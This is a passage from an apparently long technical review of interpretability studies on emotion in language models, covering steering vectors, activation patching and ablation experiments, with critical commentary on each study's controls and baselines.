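Much less text can be enough to build a steering vector. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with up to ten words for each emotion, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that these words activate in Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, then combined the most distinctive ones into a steering vector for each emotion. The vector for fear used 45 of 986 candidate features.

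Both models wrote a sentence for each of 400 neutral words, without steering and at four steering strengths. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model widely used for labelling text, scored each sentence for six emotions and neutrality. Most unsteered sentences were neutral. As steering strength increased, the score for the intended emotion rose in both models, and the scores for the other emotions generally fell. Steered sentences were compared with unsteered ones rather than with sentences steered along random directions, but this pattern across six emotions is again hard to explain as a general disturbance of the models.

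In a looser test, Wu and colleagues prompted Gemma to respond to a moving painting and steered it towards anger. The reply called the painting an insult and a slap in the face. This is closer to expressing anger than the replies in the "He feels" test, because the reply itself was angry instead of reporting someone else's feelings. They gave examples from this test but no scores.

Results varied much more from emotion to emotion in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026), which used descriptions of emotional events written by crowd workers and reworded by GPT-5.2 in a uniform style. For each emotion, the researchers extracted a principal component from the contrast between activations on descriptions of that emotion's events and activations on the other descriptions.

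As a check, Lin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models to pick their current emotion from seven labels, using ten different prompts and steering one layer at a time. They counted the layers at which the intended label beat all the others. At the best of eight steering strengths, anger and happiness each won at 29 of 88 layers, sadness at 19, fear and disgust at 7, and surprise at 6. If steering had made the choice random, each label would have won at about 12 or 13 layers. The results for fear, disgust and surprise are therefore no evidence that those directions worked, especially as the check didn't include random directions for comparison. The check also measured only which label the model chose, and a model could choose "anger" and still write calmly.

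### Steering between joy and anger

Human readers scored the output in Choi and Weber (2026), *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. The study had LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct classify Reddit comments that had emotion labels. It then trained classifiers to separate joy from anger, using the model's activations on comments that the model had labelled correctly. The study used the classifier's weights as the steering direction. As the toy example showed, such weights can be a poor choice for steering even when they are excellent for detection.

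Choi and Weber added the direction at three layers where the classifier's accuracy rose most sharply, and prompted the model with "Write one sentence." They collected 40 sentences steered towards joy and 40 steered towards anger. Without knowing how the model had produced the sentences, three people rated them from 1 to 10 for emotional tone, with 5 as neutral, and for coherence.

| Steered towards | Average tone | Average coherence |
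|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The raters agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94–0.97 on tone. But the experiment included no unsteered sentences or random directions for comparison. The missing baseline matters most for joy, because a model asked to write any sentence may well write a pleasant one. Some unknown part of the 7.29 would have appeared without steering.

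When steered with the anger direction, the model wrote hardly any sentences. Only about half of its words were recognisable English, and roughly 40% of those were expletives, even after automated filters had removed some of the worst output. Random garbling would be unlikely to produce that much profanity, so the direction carries some information about anger or hostility. But these results don't show that it can make a normal reply angrier.

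Choi and Weber suspected that a direct push from joy to anger passes through activations that the model never normally produces, so they combined a push towards neutral with a push from neutral to the target emotion. This slightly increased the share of recognisable words in the anger condition, but coherence stayed at 2.4. They used a single strength throughout, so a weaker push towards anger might have worked better.

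### Small models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* compares directions from text a model reads with directions from text it writes. For reading, the study used three prepared passages per emotion and took activations at the last token. For writing, it had the model generate ten stories per emotion and took activations halfway through each. In both cases, the study subtracted activations on neutral text.

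In all seven models that allowed a comparison, the vectors for different emotions were less similar to one another when they came from generated stories than when they came from prepared passages. In SmolLM2, for example, their average cosine was 0.357 with generated stories and 0.665 with prepared passages. The study interprets the lower figure as better separation of emotions.

I don't think that interpretation is safe, because every vector has the same neutral average subtracted from it.

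Suppose the averages contained no emotion, only independent noise with the same squared length N. Any two vectors would share the noise from the neutral average, so their dot product would be about N, while each would have a squared length of about 2N. Their cosine would therefore be about N / 2N, or 0.5. The two methods also differ in the number of texts and the token position, so comparing them can't isolate the difference between reading and writing.

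The shared baseline may also explain why the study found no opposite vectors for happiness and sadness in small models. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over all emotions, so the raw vectors add up to zero and some pairs must have negative cosines. Subtracting a neutral average doesn't force any cosine to be negative.

The steering results don't depend on how similar the vectors are. The study steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, in scenarios such as turning aggressive text calm. The emotion shifted in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases, as measured by a separate emotion classifier. In GPT-2, increasing the strength of the "calm" vector from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised the probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527.

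The steering test did not include random directions for comparison. The paper also doesn't specify whether the vectors came from prepared passages or generated stories. It describes the story method as suitable only for models with instruction training, so the GPT-2 vectors presumably came from passages. That would make the GPT-2 result a true test of whether directions learned from reading can steer writing. The vectors for the instruction-trained models could have come from either source.

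Strong steering also degraded the output of several models. Gemma-3 1B repeated words such as "contentment". Llama-3.2 3B became incoherent, and the perplexity of its text, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model, rose from 15 to 1,870. Qwen2.5 switched to Chinese, but used words that suited the emotion, such as "invade" for hostility. A classifier might count "contentment contentment" as a success, so a measured shift toward the intended emotion doesn't guarantee a usable reply in that tone.

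### A speech model

Kuli's study of Moshi has the most thorough controls and the clearest failure. Kuli derived the directions from recordings of ten speakers, with 800 clips for each emotion. He wrote the recordings into the model's own output stream, as though Moshi were speaking them rather than hearing them, and fed in the transcripts as the text that Moshi generates alongside its speech. The directions therefore fall somewhere between reading and expression.

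Moshi then spoke 720 neutral sentences with each direction added. A speech classifier, emotion2vec, gave each clip a probability for every emotion, and Kuli compared the averages with the scores for real emotional speech. In a second test, Moshi generated its own replies to emotional speech.

| Direction added | Intended emotion, unsteered | Intended emotion, steered | Real speech | Strongest other emotion when steered | Intended emotion, steered in free dialogue |
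|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.035 | 0.650 | 0.448 | Happy, 0.037 | 0.313 |
| Happy | 0.163 | 0.481 | 0.633 | Surprised, 0.276 | 0.331 |
| Angry | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.717 | Happy, 0.328 | 0.189 |
| Surprised | 0.004 | 0.136 | 0.458 | Happy, 0.463 | 0.143 |

Only sadness reached the level of real speech, scoring 145% of its target. That score is partly an artefact, because Kuli excluded steered clips with little audible speech but kept such clips in the real recordings. A different set of real sad clips, filtered the same way, averaged 0.720, which would put steered sadness at about 90%. Anger reached only a quarter of its target.

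Kuli tested four random directions on 240 sentences each. Happiness scored only 0.16 to 0.24 with these, so the 0.328 under the anger direction isn't just the effect of disturbing the model in general.

Moshi does distinguish anger from happiness internally. At one of the steered layers, a classifier could tell them apart from Moshi's activations 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The problem seems to come from computing the directions as differences of means. The resulting directions for anger, happiness and surprise share a large component, which may represent something like high energy, so steering with any of them also adds that component.

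Kuli tested this by removing part of the shared component and restoring the vector to its original length. On a set of 240 sentences, removing half of the component raised the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 and lowered the happiness score from 0.334 to 0.162. Removing all of it lowered the anger score to 0.016. Steering toward anger apparently depends on part of the component it shares with happiness. The same treatment gave worse results for surprise.

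Moshi's audio system also limits the result. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through the model's output stage, their average anger score dropped from 0.791 to 0.315. Steered anger reached 56% of that lower ceiling. The output system can therefore cause a poor result in the read-then-steer test even if the direction is right.

### What a successful test shows

When the test succeeds, adding the direction is enough to shift the tone of the output in that model, at that strength and with that kind of prompt. The evidence for this is good, covering several model families and directions learned from stories, single words and event descriptions. Results from Claude and from Wu and colleagues also show effects specific to individual emotions. The evidence is weaker for angry replies in ordinary conversation, where Claude's "I feel" answers barely changed and Llama's sentences became incoherent.

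Adding the direction can change a reply's tone even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to set it. One reason is that steering may move the activation much further along the direction than normal. In Sofroniew and colleagues' list of 64 activities, the highest reading on the "blissful" vector was 0.038. If these readings are cosine similarities, like those for the twelve emotional messages, steering with a vector half as long as the activation would raise that reading more than tenfold, to nearly 0.5. The model may respond to such a large change in ways that aren't involved when it writes a cheerful reply without steering.

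The direction may also work mainly by promoting emotional vocabulary. When the researchers multiplied Claude's "angry" vector by the model's output weights, the most promoted words included "anger", "rage" and "fury". Part of the vector's effect can therefore be to make these words more likely directly, without affecting whatever normally determines how Claude responds to the user. This would fit the strong results for "He feels", where an emotion word comes next, and the weak ones for "What just happened?", where one is rarely needed.

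To show that a model normally uses the direction to express anger, researchers would need to find that activations along it rise before angry replies, and that removing it makes those replies less angry. Adding the direction can't show this, because the model might normally set its tone along a different direction that has the same effect on later layers.

Even if a direction steers replies successfully, another might work better. Kuli's anger direction improved after a simple adjustment, and in Tigges and colleagues' test, a direction trained to reverse the model's sentiment judgements did so about three times as often as the difference-of-means direction. Directions learned from a model's own emotional replies might also steer better than directions learned from text it reads. If so, the reading directions would still be usable for expression, but it would be harder to argue that the model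 uses the same direction to recognise an emotion and to express it.

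## Directions learned from the model's own emotional replies

Researchers can find an expression direction by having a model answer the same message in several emotions, then subtracting the activations for one emotion from those for another. The message's topic and its own emotional content cancel because they are the same in each case. Story vectors lack this control, since an angry story and a calm story about the same fallen tree recount different events.

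### One event, six emotional replies

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, applied this idea to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. For example, someone submits a weekly report, and the manager praises it, acknowledges it or asks for a rewrite. None of the 480 descriptions names an emotion. Llama responded to each description six times, once with the instruction "Always reply in anger" and once with the equivalent instruction for each of sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. GPT-4o-mini judged that 98.85% of the replies had the requested tone.

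The activations come from the last token of the input, before the model has written any of its reply. If h(s, e) is the activation for situation s and emotion e, Wang and colleagues first computed

h(s, e) − mean of h(s, e′) over all six emotions e′

They then averaged these differences over all situations and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction for emotion e at each layer.

In the raw activations, the six emotions formed visible clusters from layer 9 of 28. By layer 12, anger lay close to disgust and sadness close to fear. After the subtraction, the emotions separated much sooner, and a classifier could tell them apart perfectly at the first layer, which seems too early for a plan of the reply. The classifier may instead be detecting the one word that differs between the six prompts, since the first attention block can copy information about that word to the last position.

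To test the directions, Wang and colleagues removed the emotional instruction and steered the model on 480 new descriptions:

h′ = h + 8 · RMS(h) · v

RMS(h), the root mean square of the entries of h, equals |h|/√d, where d is the number of entries. Here d is 3,072, so each push is about 14% of the activation's length. The pushes were applied at layers 11 to 20, only at the last input token. The replies had the intended tone 91.22% of the time.

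### From directions to circuits

Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that write along these directions. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by the neuron's activation g, to the residual stream. Its contribution to an emotion direction v is therefore g(w · v), and they ranked the neurons in each layer by this number. They also switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how far the projection onto v fell.

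Switching off the top two to four neurons in every layer of Llama sharply lowered the total projection, and switching off as many as 128 lowered it only a little more. Switching off a few attention heads had a similarly large effect, while switching off random neurons or heads had almost none. In the opposite test, the researchers removed the instruction and added the average change it normally causes in the top-ranked units to those units, which raised the projection.

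The neuron result follows partly from how the neurons were ranked. A neuron's score is how much the projection at its own layer drops when the neuron is off, so the top-ranked neurons are almost bound to reduce the projection more than random ones do. The ablation tests also measured the projection and not the tone of the reply, so they don't establish that Llama needs these neurons to write angrily.

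The researchers built a circuit for each emotion by shifting each of the 56 attention and feed-forward blocks slightly along its emotion direction and measuring how much the final layer's activations changed. They then divided 560 units among the blocks, giving every block a minimum number and the more influential blocks extra. Circuits for different emotions had little overlap in neurons (0.056 on average) but much more in attention heads (0.454). When the researchers left the instruction out of the prompt and added the changes it usually causes in these units, 99.65% of replies had the right tone.

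The table gives the percentage of replies with the intended tone for the new descriptions. It includes results from a repeat of the study on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for which the circuit figures were measured at double strength.

| Emotion | Llama, prompted | Llama, steered | Llama, circuit | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, steered | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
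| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 98.96 | 91.22 | 99.65 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

On Llama, the circuit only narrowly beat prompting, with 10 failures against 30 in 2,880 replies. Steering failed about 250 times, mostly on surprise. The circuit and steering interventions also differ in strength and in the layers they reach, so it isn't clear that intervening on individual units helped. The judge gave only a yes or no on tone, so the results don't show whether the replies stayed coherent and relevant.

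The Qwen results are much weaker. Steering almost never produced a negative emotion, which Wang and colleagues attribute to safety training. That may be right, but the circuit produced disgust every time and anger in fewer than one reply in five, and it isn't obvious why safety training would block anger but not disgust. The sadness circuit's effect also depended heavily on the event, as it worked on 96% of bad outcomes and 32% of good ones. The choice of attention heads looks doubtful too, because switching off one chosen head per layer lowered the projection by 62 to 153, while switching off one random head per layer lowered it by 129.

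### Averaging over the reply

Dong, Jin and colleagues had earlier used a simpler subtraction in *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors* (2025). GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 questions for each of five emotions, and each model answered them once under a neutral prompt and once under a prompt asking for the emotion. The emotion vector is the average difference between the two runs over what the paper calls "output tokens", presumably the tokens of the reply.

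Wang and colleagues compare each emotion with the other five, which removes whatever all six share. Dong and colleagues compare each emotion with neutral, so their vectors can share a large component for being emotional in general. Most of their tests use the average of the five vectors, which represents this shared component. These tests therefore give more evidence about making a reply emotional than about making it angry or sad.

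Adding the average vector raised a classifier's score for emotional text in ten of eleven models, including from 0.33 to 0.85 in Llama 3.1. But the share of Llama's replies that stayed on topic fell from 0.93 to 0.61, and to 0.32 at double strength. One reason may be that Dong and colleagues added the full vector at every layer. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total by the last layer can be far larger than the change an emotional prompt causes.

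The sample replies also leave it unclear whose emotion the vectors represent. When asked when the store closes, the steered model wrote a dialogue in which a second speaker was relieved to hear the answer. When asked how it felt to lose a close friend, the model steered with the sadness vector offered the user condolences, while the unsteered model said that it has no personal experiences. A vector learned from replies to sad questions can apparently make the model express sympathy as well as sadness.

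Chen and colleagues (2025) use a similar method in *Persona Vectors* for traits such as sycophancy. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a strong model writes pairs of system prompts that encourage and discourage a trait, and a judge scores the replies from 0 to 100 for that trait. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for replies with and without the trait, averaged over all reply tokens. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applies this method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To remove replies that ignore the instruction, it keeps only those that score above 50 when the prompt encourages the trait or below 50 when the prompt discourages it.

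The discouraging prompt shapes the vector as much as the encouraging one. *Neural Transparency* uses one discouraging prompt that instructs the model to answer with detachment, stick to facts and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. The resulting vector will partly separate talk about feelings from talk about facts, whatever emotion the reply expresses.

A cleaning step can also remove the signal. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) start from the same emotional-minus-neutral differences as Dong and colleagues. They then subtract the average difference for each emotion, which they regard as a bias from the task, but Dong and colleagues use that same average as their vector. The remaining differences average to zero. Yong and colleagues remove several of their larger axes of variation and use the largest one left.

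Such an axis describes how replies in one emotion differ from each other, and the mathematics doesn't determine which end is the emotional one. Even so, adding it at the final layer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average emotion score from 69.5 to 84.2 at the highest strength. Perhaps the axis captured differences in the replies' intensity. No layers come after the final one, so the immediate effect of adding the axis there is to make certain words more likely.

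### Three directions for empathy

A supportive reply needn't share the user's emotion, so empathy is a useful comparison. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, split empathy into three parts: expressing warmth or concern, showing understanding of the person's situation, and asking about it. For each part, they took 100 real Reddit exchanges in which the reply did this and 100 in which it didn't. They ran the exchanges through three models and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the final token of the reply.

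People wrote these replies, and the model only processed them in the position where its own reply would go. The directions were therefore learned from text the model read, although it is the kind of text an assistant would produce.

At layer 15, the directions for warmth, understanding and asking questions each increased their own part of empathy in all three models, according to classifiers trained on human annotations. The gain in warmth was small, between 0.08 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 2. The direction for asking questions also slightly lowered warmth and understanding in every model. Its cosine with the direction for understanding was −0.45 to −0.53, but it was nearly orthogonal to the direction for warmth (0.08 to 0.13).

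Part of this opposition comes from the sample. In a check on Llama, Ha and colleagues balanced the replies being compared so that, for example, those with and without questions showed equal warmth and understanding. The cosine between the directions for questions and understanding went from −0.41 to −0.14. People who ask questions on Reddit may do less interpreting in the same reply, and a difference of means makes this pattern in the data look like a property of the model. The three directions remain separate even after balancing, so there is no single "empathy direction" here to compare with a direction for the user's distress.

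### The instruction, the words and the plan

A direction learned from emotional replies can reflect at least three things. The first two are the instruction to be emotional, which stays in the context while the model writes, and the text of the reply, such as the word "furious" or a row of exclamation marks. The third, which matters most for expression, is whatever the model computes in advance that determines the reply's tone.

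| Recipe | Where the activations come from | What else can enter the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Last token of the input | The emotion word in the instruction |
| Dong and colleagues | Output tokens | The instruction, emotional wording, emotionality in general |
| Persona vectors | All tokens of the reply | The instruction, wording, features of the opposite prompt |
| Ha and colleagues | Last token of a human reply | Topic, length, other parts of empathy |

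Wang and colleagues took activations before the reply, so the reply's wording can't affect the direction. But the direction could still represent the instruction to express an emotion rather than the model's plan to express it, and steering can't separate the two. If the anger direction at layer 11 represented only "the system prompt asks for anger", adding it would still make the replies angry, because the model follows system prompts. The circuit experiment has the same problem, since it reproduces the changes that the instruction causes.

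A direction averaged over the tokens of an angry reply is partly a reading direction, because the model processes the angry words it has already written with the same layers that would process a user's. It should therefore resemble directions from emotional text more closely than a direction from the last input token does. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes persona vectors from the prompt tokens, the last prompt token and the reply tokens, but steers only with those from the reply tokens. Computing anger directions in the same three ways would allow a direct test of this prediction.

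Researchers could also run the finished replies through the model again without the instruction, so that the direction would mostly reflect the replies' wording. Or they could collect replies to one neutral prompt and compare the angry ones with the rest, so that both groups have the same instructions.

Evidence from risk-taking suggests that how a direction is built matters. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions in nine ways and compared their effects with those of random directions. Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people, including a persona vector, often changed how models answered questionnaires about risk, but did not clearly change how they played gambling games in any of 40 combinations of method, model and game. Directions built from the models' own choices in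 a game changed play in all 16 combinations but had little effect on questionnaire answers.

Directions learned from explicit commands, such as "flip as many cards as possible", affected both questionnaire answers and play. But after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, such as wording about large quantities, only 32% of the effect on play remained. An instruction to reply in anger could contain similar cues. The different results for questionnaires and play also suggest that saying "I am furious" and replying furiously to a question about shop hours may need different directions, even though both count as expressing anger.

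### Comparisons with reading directions

No one appears to have published the cosine similarity between a direction learned from a model's own emotional replies and one learned from emotional text that the same model reads. Nor does anyone seem to have tested reply-derived emotion directions as detectors on unseen messages, as Khan and colleagues tested their vectors on labelled texts. Wang and colleagues' perfect classification doesn't fill this gap, because the prompts they classified name the emotion.

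The nearest result uses stories rather than replies. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* compared vectors from emotional passages that a model read with vectors from stories that it wrote. For each set, the study calculated the cosine between every pair of emotions, such as anger and fear, and then correlated the two lists of cosines. The rank correlation was 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B.

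If the reading and writing vectors were identical, their correlation would be 1. But the two sets also differed in layer, token position and the average subtracted from them. Changing eight such details within the story-writing method alone gave even lower correlations, 0.019 and 0.033, so reading and writing disagree no more than two ways of measuring writing do. The study may also have used very few distinct stories. It reports running each of five story templates ten times, always choosing the most probable token, which should produce the same story on all ten runs.

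Ha and colleagues provide a rough comparison for empathy. They gave models personas, such as a cynical person, an empathetic person or an engineer, and measured how each persona shifted the average activation over the model's own reply. The three empathy directions together captured only about 3% of the squared length of these shifts, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.17 between a shift and the closest combination of the three directions. This is well above chance but small. The cynical persona still affected empathy, lowering warmth in Llama's replies by 0.55.

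This is weak evidence against a shared direction. The empathy directions come from the last token of a reply, while the shifts are averaged over all of a reply's tokens. An engineer persona also changes much besides empathy. *From Encoding to Generation* also applied reading directions to a model's own replies, but only to look for the user's emotion.

Wang and colleagues' 480 descriptions would allow a more direct test, in which the model reads them without any emotional instruction. If the happiness direction also detects happiness in what the model reads, good outcomes should score higher on it than bad ones. The scores would have to come from the description's tokens, because scores at the end of the input may reflect the reply the model is about to write.

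## Interventions that change which emotion the model recognises

The read-then-steer test changes a model's activations while it writes. Researchers can also change the activations while the model reads a text, then check whether it judges the text differently. If the model uses the same anger direction for recognition and expression, adding that direction to its activations as it reads a message should make it more likely to call the message angry.

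An intervention can change a model's response to an emotional message in three ways, which studies often treat as one. Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord has kept the deposit again. The intervention might change the model's label for the message from "anger" to "fear". It might leave the label alone but change the model's attitude to the content, so that its reply sides with the landlord. Or it might change only the tone, so that the model still labels the message correctly and its reply sides with the tenant, but curtly.

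Most experiments measure the label the model gives an emotion, usually a word such as "anger". An intervention that only makes the model more likely to produce that word can therefore look like a change in recognition. In an early experiment of this kind, Tigges and colleagues (2023) used a trained direction to reverse about half of a model's judgements of film-review phrases. The experiment covered only positive and negative sentiment, so it doesn't show whether an intervention can make a model mistake anger for sadness.

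### Changing activations just before the answer

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) used descriptions of real events by people who also reported what they had felt. Each prompt contained two solved examples, then a new description followed by "Answer:". The model's answer was whichever of 13 emotion labels it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was about 40% or higher, compared with about 50% for human readers. The later experiments used only texts that the model had labelled correctly.

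Their main method was activation patching. They ran a model on a sad text, for example, saved its activations at the last token, and pasted them into its run on a joyful text. If the model then labelled the joyful text "sadness", the pasted activations were enough to determine its answer.

This worked in ten models from five families. In Llama 3.2 1B, pasting in the output of the attention blocks changed the label mainly around layers 9 to 11 of 16, while pasting in the whole residual stream worked from about layer 10 onward. When the researchers asked for the first word of the text instead, the final layers mattered most, so the model doesn't settle every kind of answer in the middle layers.

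The late-layer results are weak evidence about recognition, because the residual stream at the last token already largely contains the answer, so replacing it replaces the answer. The attention results are more informative, because attention carries information from the description to the last token. But patching transfers everything in the activation, so it doesn't isolate an emotion direction.

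Tak and colleagues also tested directions by adding a classifier's weights for an emotion at different layers of Llama 3.2 1B. This had little effect in the early layers, but after layer 9 it often produced the intended label when the weights were added strongly enough. In this model, then, a direction that detects an emotion can also control the label. However, the model's answer matched the human label for every text in the sample, so the classifier may have learned to detect the upcoming answer as much as the emotion in the text.

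A more indirect intervention used appraisals, which are judgements about an event that psychologists link to emotions, such as how pleasant it was and who caused it. The people who described the events had rated them on these questions. Tak and colleagues fitted a direction to each set of ratings, removed its overlap with the other appraisal directions, and added it at layer 9:

z = (I − P)v, then h′ = h + b · z / |z|

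Here v is the fitted direction, P projects onto the space spanned by the other appraisal directions, and b is the strength. Raising other people's apparent responsibility for the event produced more "anger" labels, and lowering it produced more "guilt". Raising pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride". Raising pleasantness while lowering other people's responsibility increased "pride", but "joy" disappeared.

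This pattern is hard to explain as a general disturbance and looks more like a changed judgement than a push towards one word. But events in the data that involve anger also have high ratings for other people's responsibility, so a direction fitted to those ratings will partly separate anger from guilt anyway. Tak and colleagues accept that the appraisals may correlate with the emotions without causing them.

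### Training a module to change the label

Adding a fixed direction shifts the activations for every text in the same way. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) instead trained a small module for each target emotion to compute a shift that depends on the activation. They first had models process sentences rewritten in different emotions and found the main axes along which the activations varied. At selected layers, the module takes the activation's position on 40 of these axes, computes the shift with a small nonlinear network, and adds it to the activation.

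The training rewards the module when the model names the target emotion, and penalises it for changing the final-layer activations. Averaged over nine labels, this raised the share of English texts that Llama 3.1 8B labelled with the target emotion from 9% to 83%. The share reached 91% in OLMo 2 and Ministral. Results were similar overall in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Hindi, though Hindi was often harder. The method also failed in some English cases. On one collection of Reddit comments, Llama labelled 8% of texts "fear" both before and after the intervention.

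Reichman and colleagues describe this as changing the model's perception of emotion while preserving meaning. The evidence for both claims is indirect. The training rewards the emotion word, so the module could succeed by changing the answer without changing how the model interprets the text. They measure whether meaning is preserved by how similar the final-layer activations are before and after the change, but similar activations don't guarantee that the model would still answer questions about the text correctly.

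In one of the sample rewrites, steering reverses how the writer felt about an event but leaves the event unchanged. The original writer says that they waited in line longer than usual and didn't feel impatient. In the steered version, they are struggling to contain their frustration.

These rewrites are also relevant to whether recognition and expression share a mechanism, because the same method that changes the label can make the model write in the target emotion. This could mean that both tasks use the same representation, or that a module promotes emotional words in both. Reichman and colleagues give only three examples of the rewrites and no scores for them.

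The module's nonlinearity is also a problem for the idea of a single direction. In tests on three combinations of emotion and dataset, removing the nonlinearity cut the success rate from 99.7% to 25.9%, from 42.7% to 11.0% and from 32.7% to 1.3%. Without it, the module could still have learned to add a fixed vector, but apparently this didn't work well. However, training was unstable. For anger, using three axes gave a success rate of 100% and using five gave 2.4%, so a failed training run is only weak evidence that no fixed direction would work.

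### Changing only the words being read

Khan and colleagues tested reading more cleanly in their two Qwen2.5 models. They asked the models whether a text was positive or negative, and added directions only to the activations on the text. They added nothing to the instruction or the position where the model answers, so any effect on the answer had to come through the model's processing of the text. The models also answered "positive" or "negative" rather than naming an emotion.

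The main direction pointed from the average of four negative emotions to the average of four positive ones. On tweets, pushing each activation along this direction by 5% of its length moved the log-odds of "positive" over "negative" by 0.39 in the smaller model and 1.21 in the larger one. A shift of 1.21 multiplies the odds by about 3.4, which would turn an even chance of "positive" into a 77% chance. The most effective of 50 random directions moved the log-odds by 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger one.

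These results come from directions with the main variation in neutral text removed. Without that removal, the effects were 0.11 and 0.28, within the range of the random directions, so testing only the unmodified directions could easily have suggested that they had no special effect on reading.

Directions for individual emotions also shifted the answers. In the larger model, the joy direction pushed answers towards "positive" by 1.07 and the sadness direction pushed them towards "negative" by 0.82. But because the model could only answer "positive" or "negative", the experiment can't show whether the sadness direction made a tweet seem sad or just negative.

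### Removing emotion directions and neurons

As with tone, removing a direction is a better test of normal use than adding one, but the results depend heavily on the method.

In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond mainly to one emotion. When they set these neurons to zero, the model's accuracy at recognising the emotion rose for five of six emotions, by as much as 7.9 points for anger, and fell only for surprise. If the model relied on these neurons to recognise the emotion, its accuracy should have fallen.

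Zheng and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate when the selected ones are silenced, so they developed a method that only weakens them. It selects the neurons whose activity differs most between target texts and other texts, then widens or strengthens the intervention if accuracy on development data hasn't fallen. Accuracy dropped by 7.9 to 14.3 points on test data and also dropped on a second dataset.

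That is only modest evidence that the model relies on these particular neurons. The method adjusts itself when it fails to lower accuracy, and the study doesn't report the effect of the same procedure on randomly chosen neurons. Damaging almost any large set of neurons might lower accuracy if researchers could tune the damage.

Khan and colleagues used random controls when they removed emotion directions. They had built their eight directions from GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments. Because each contrasts one emotion with the other seven, the eight add up to zero and span at most seven dimensions. The researchers removed the part of each activation that lay in this space:

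h′ = h − b · Ph

P projects onto the emotion space, and b is the fraction of that projection removed, so b = 1 removes it completely. Full removal lowered accuracy on 600 tweets from the TweetEval benchmark by more than 9 points in both models, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than 1 point.

This comparison isn't fair, because removing the same number of dimensions can change an activation by very different amounts. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a squared length of 25. Deleting the first number removes 36% of the squared length, while deleting the second removes 64%. The second deletion could do more damage to later layers simply because it is larger, whatever the two numbers represent.

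In the smaller Qwen model, removing the emotion space changed activations by 4.66% of their squared length, compared with 0.77% for removing random spaces. In the larger model, the figures were 8.10% and 0.35%. Khan and colleagues therefore scaled down the emotion removal for each tweet to match the size of the change from random removal.

| TweetEval accuracy (%) | Smaller model | Larger model |
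|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.17 | 87.50 |
| Full removal of the emotion space | 77.83 | 77.83 |
| Removal of random spaces | 86.39 | 87.04 |
| Emotion removal scaled to match random | 84.00 | 85.94 |

After matching, removing emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger one, or about 14 and 7 extra mistakes on 600 tweets. Both effects were statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons, but the larger model's result was borderline (p = 0.042), and a stricter method gave a range that included zero. On sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), the differences were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after the correction.

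The models could still make substantial use of the emotion directions despite these small effects. The size of the change grows with the square of b, so the average figures imply that matching removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. The models may tolerate a partial loss but not a complete one. Researchers could test this by comparing full removal with the removal of directions that are unrelated to emotion but along which activations vary just as much.

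Removing the emotion space also removes much of the models' general information about good and bad. The space contains 57–59% of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces. So even a larger effect wouldn't show that the models judge a tweet negative by recognising anger or sadness in it.

### Detecting emotion and naming it

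Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, argues that language models use separate mechanisms to detect that a text is emotional and to identify which emotion it contains.

The study mainly uses 96 short vignettes covering eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them without emotion words. In one about grief, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photo and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. The study compares them with 80 texts that contain emotional vocabulary, and with neutral texts on the same topics.

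In six Llama and Gemma models, probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes almost perfectly, and could do so within the first 9–38% of the layers. Keeman tested one probe on 24 detailed but unemotional stories to check that the probes weren't just detecting vivid writing. It gave these stories an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes.

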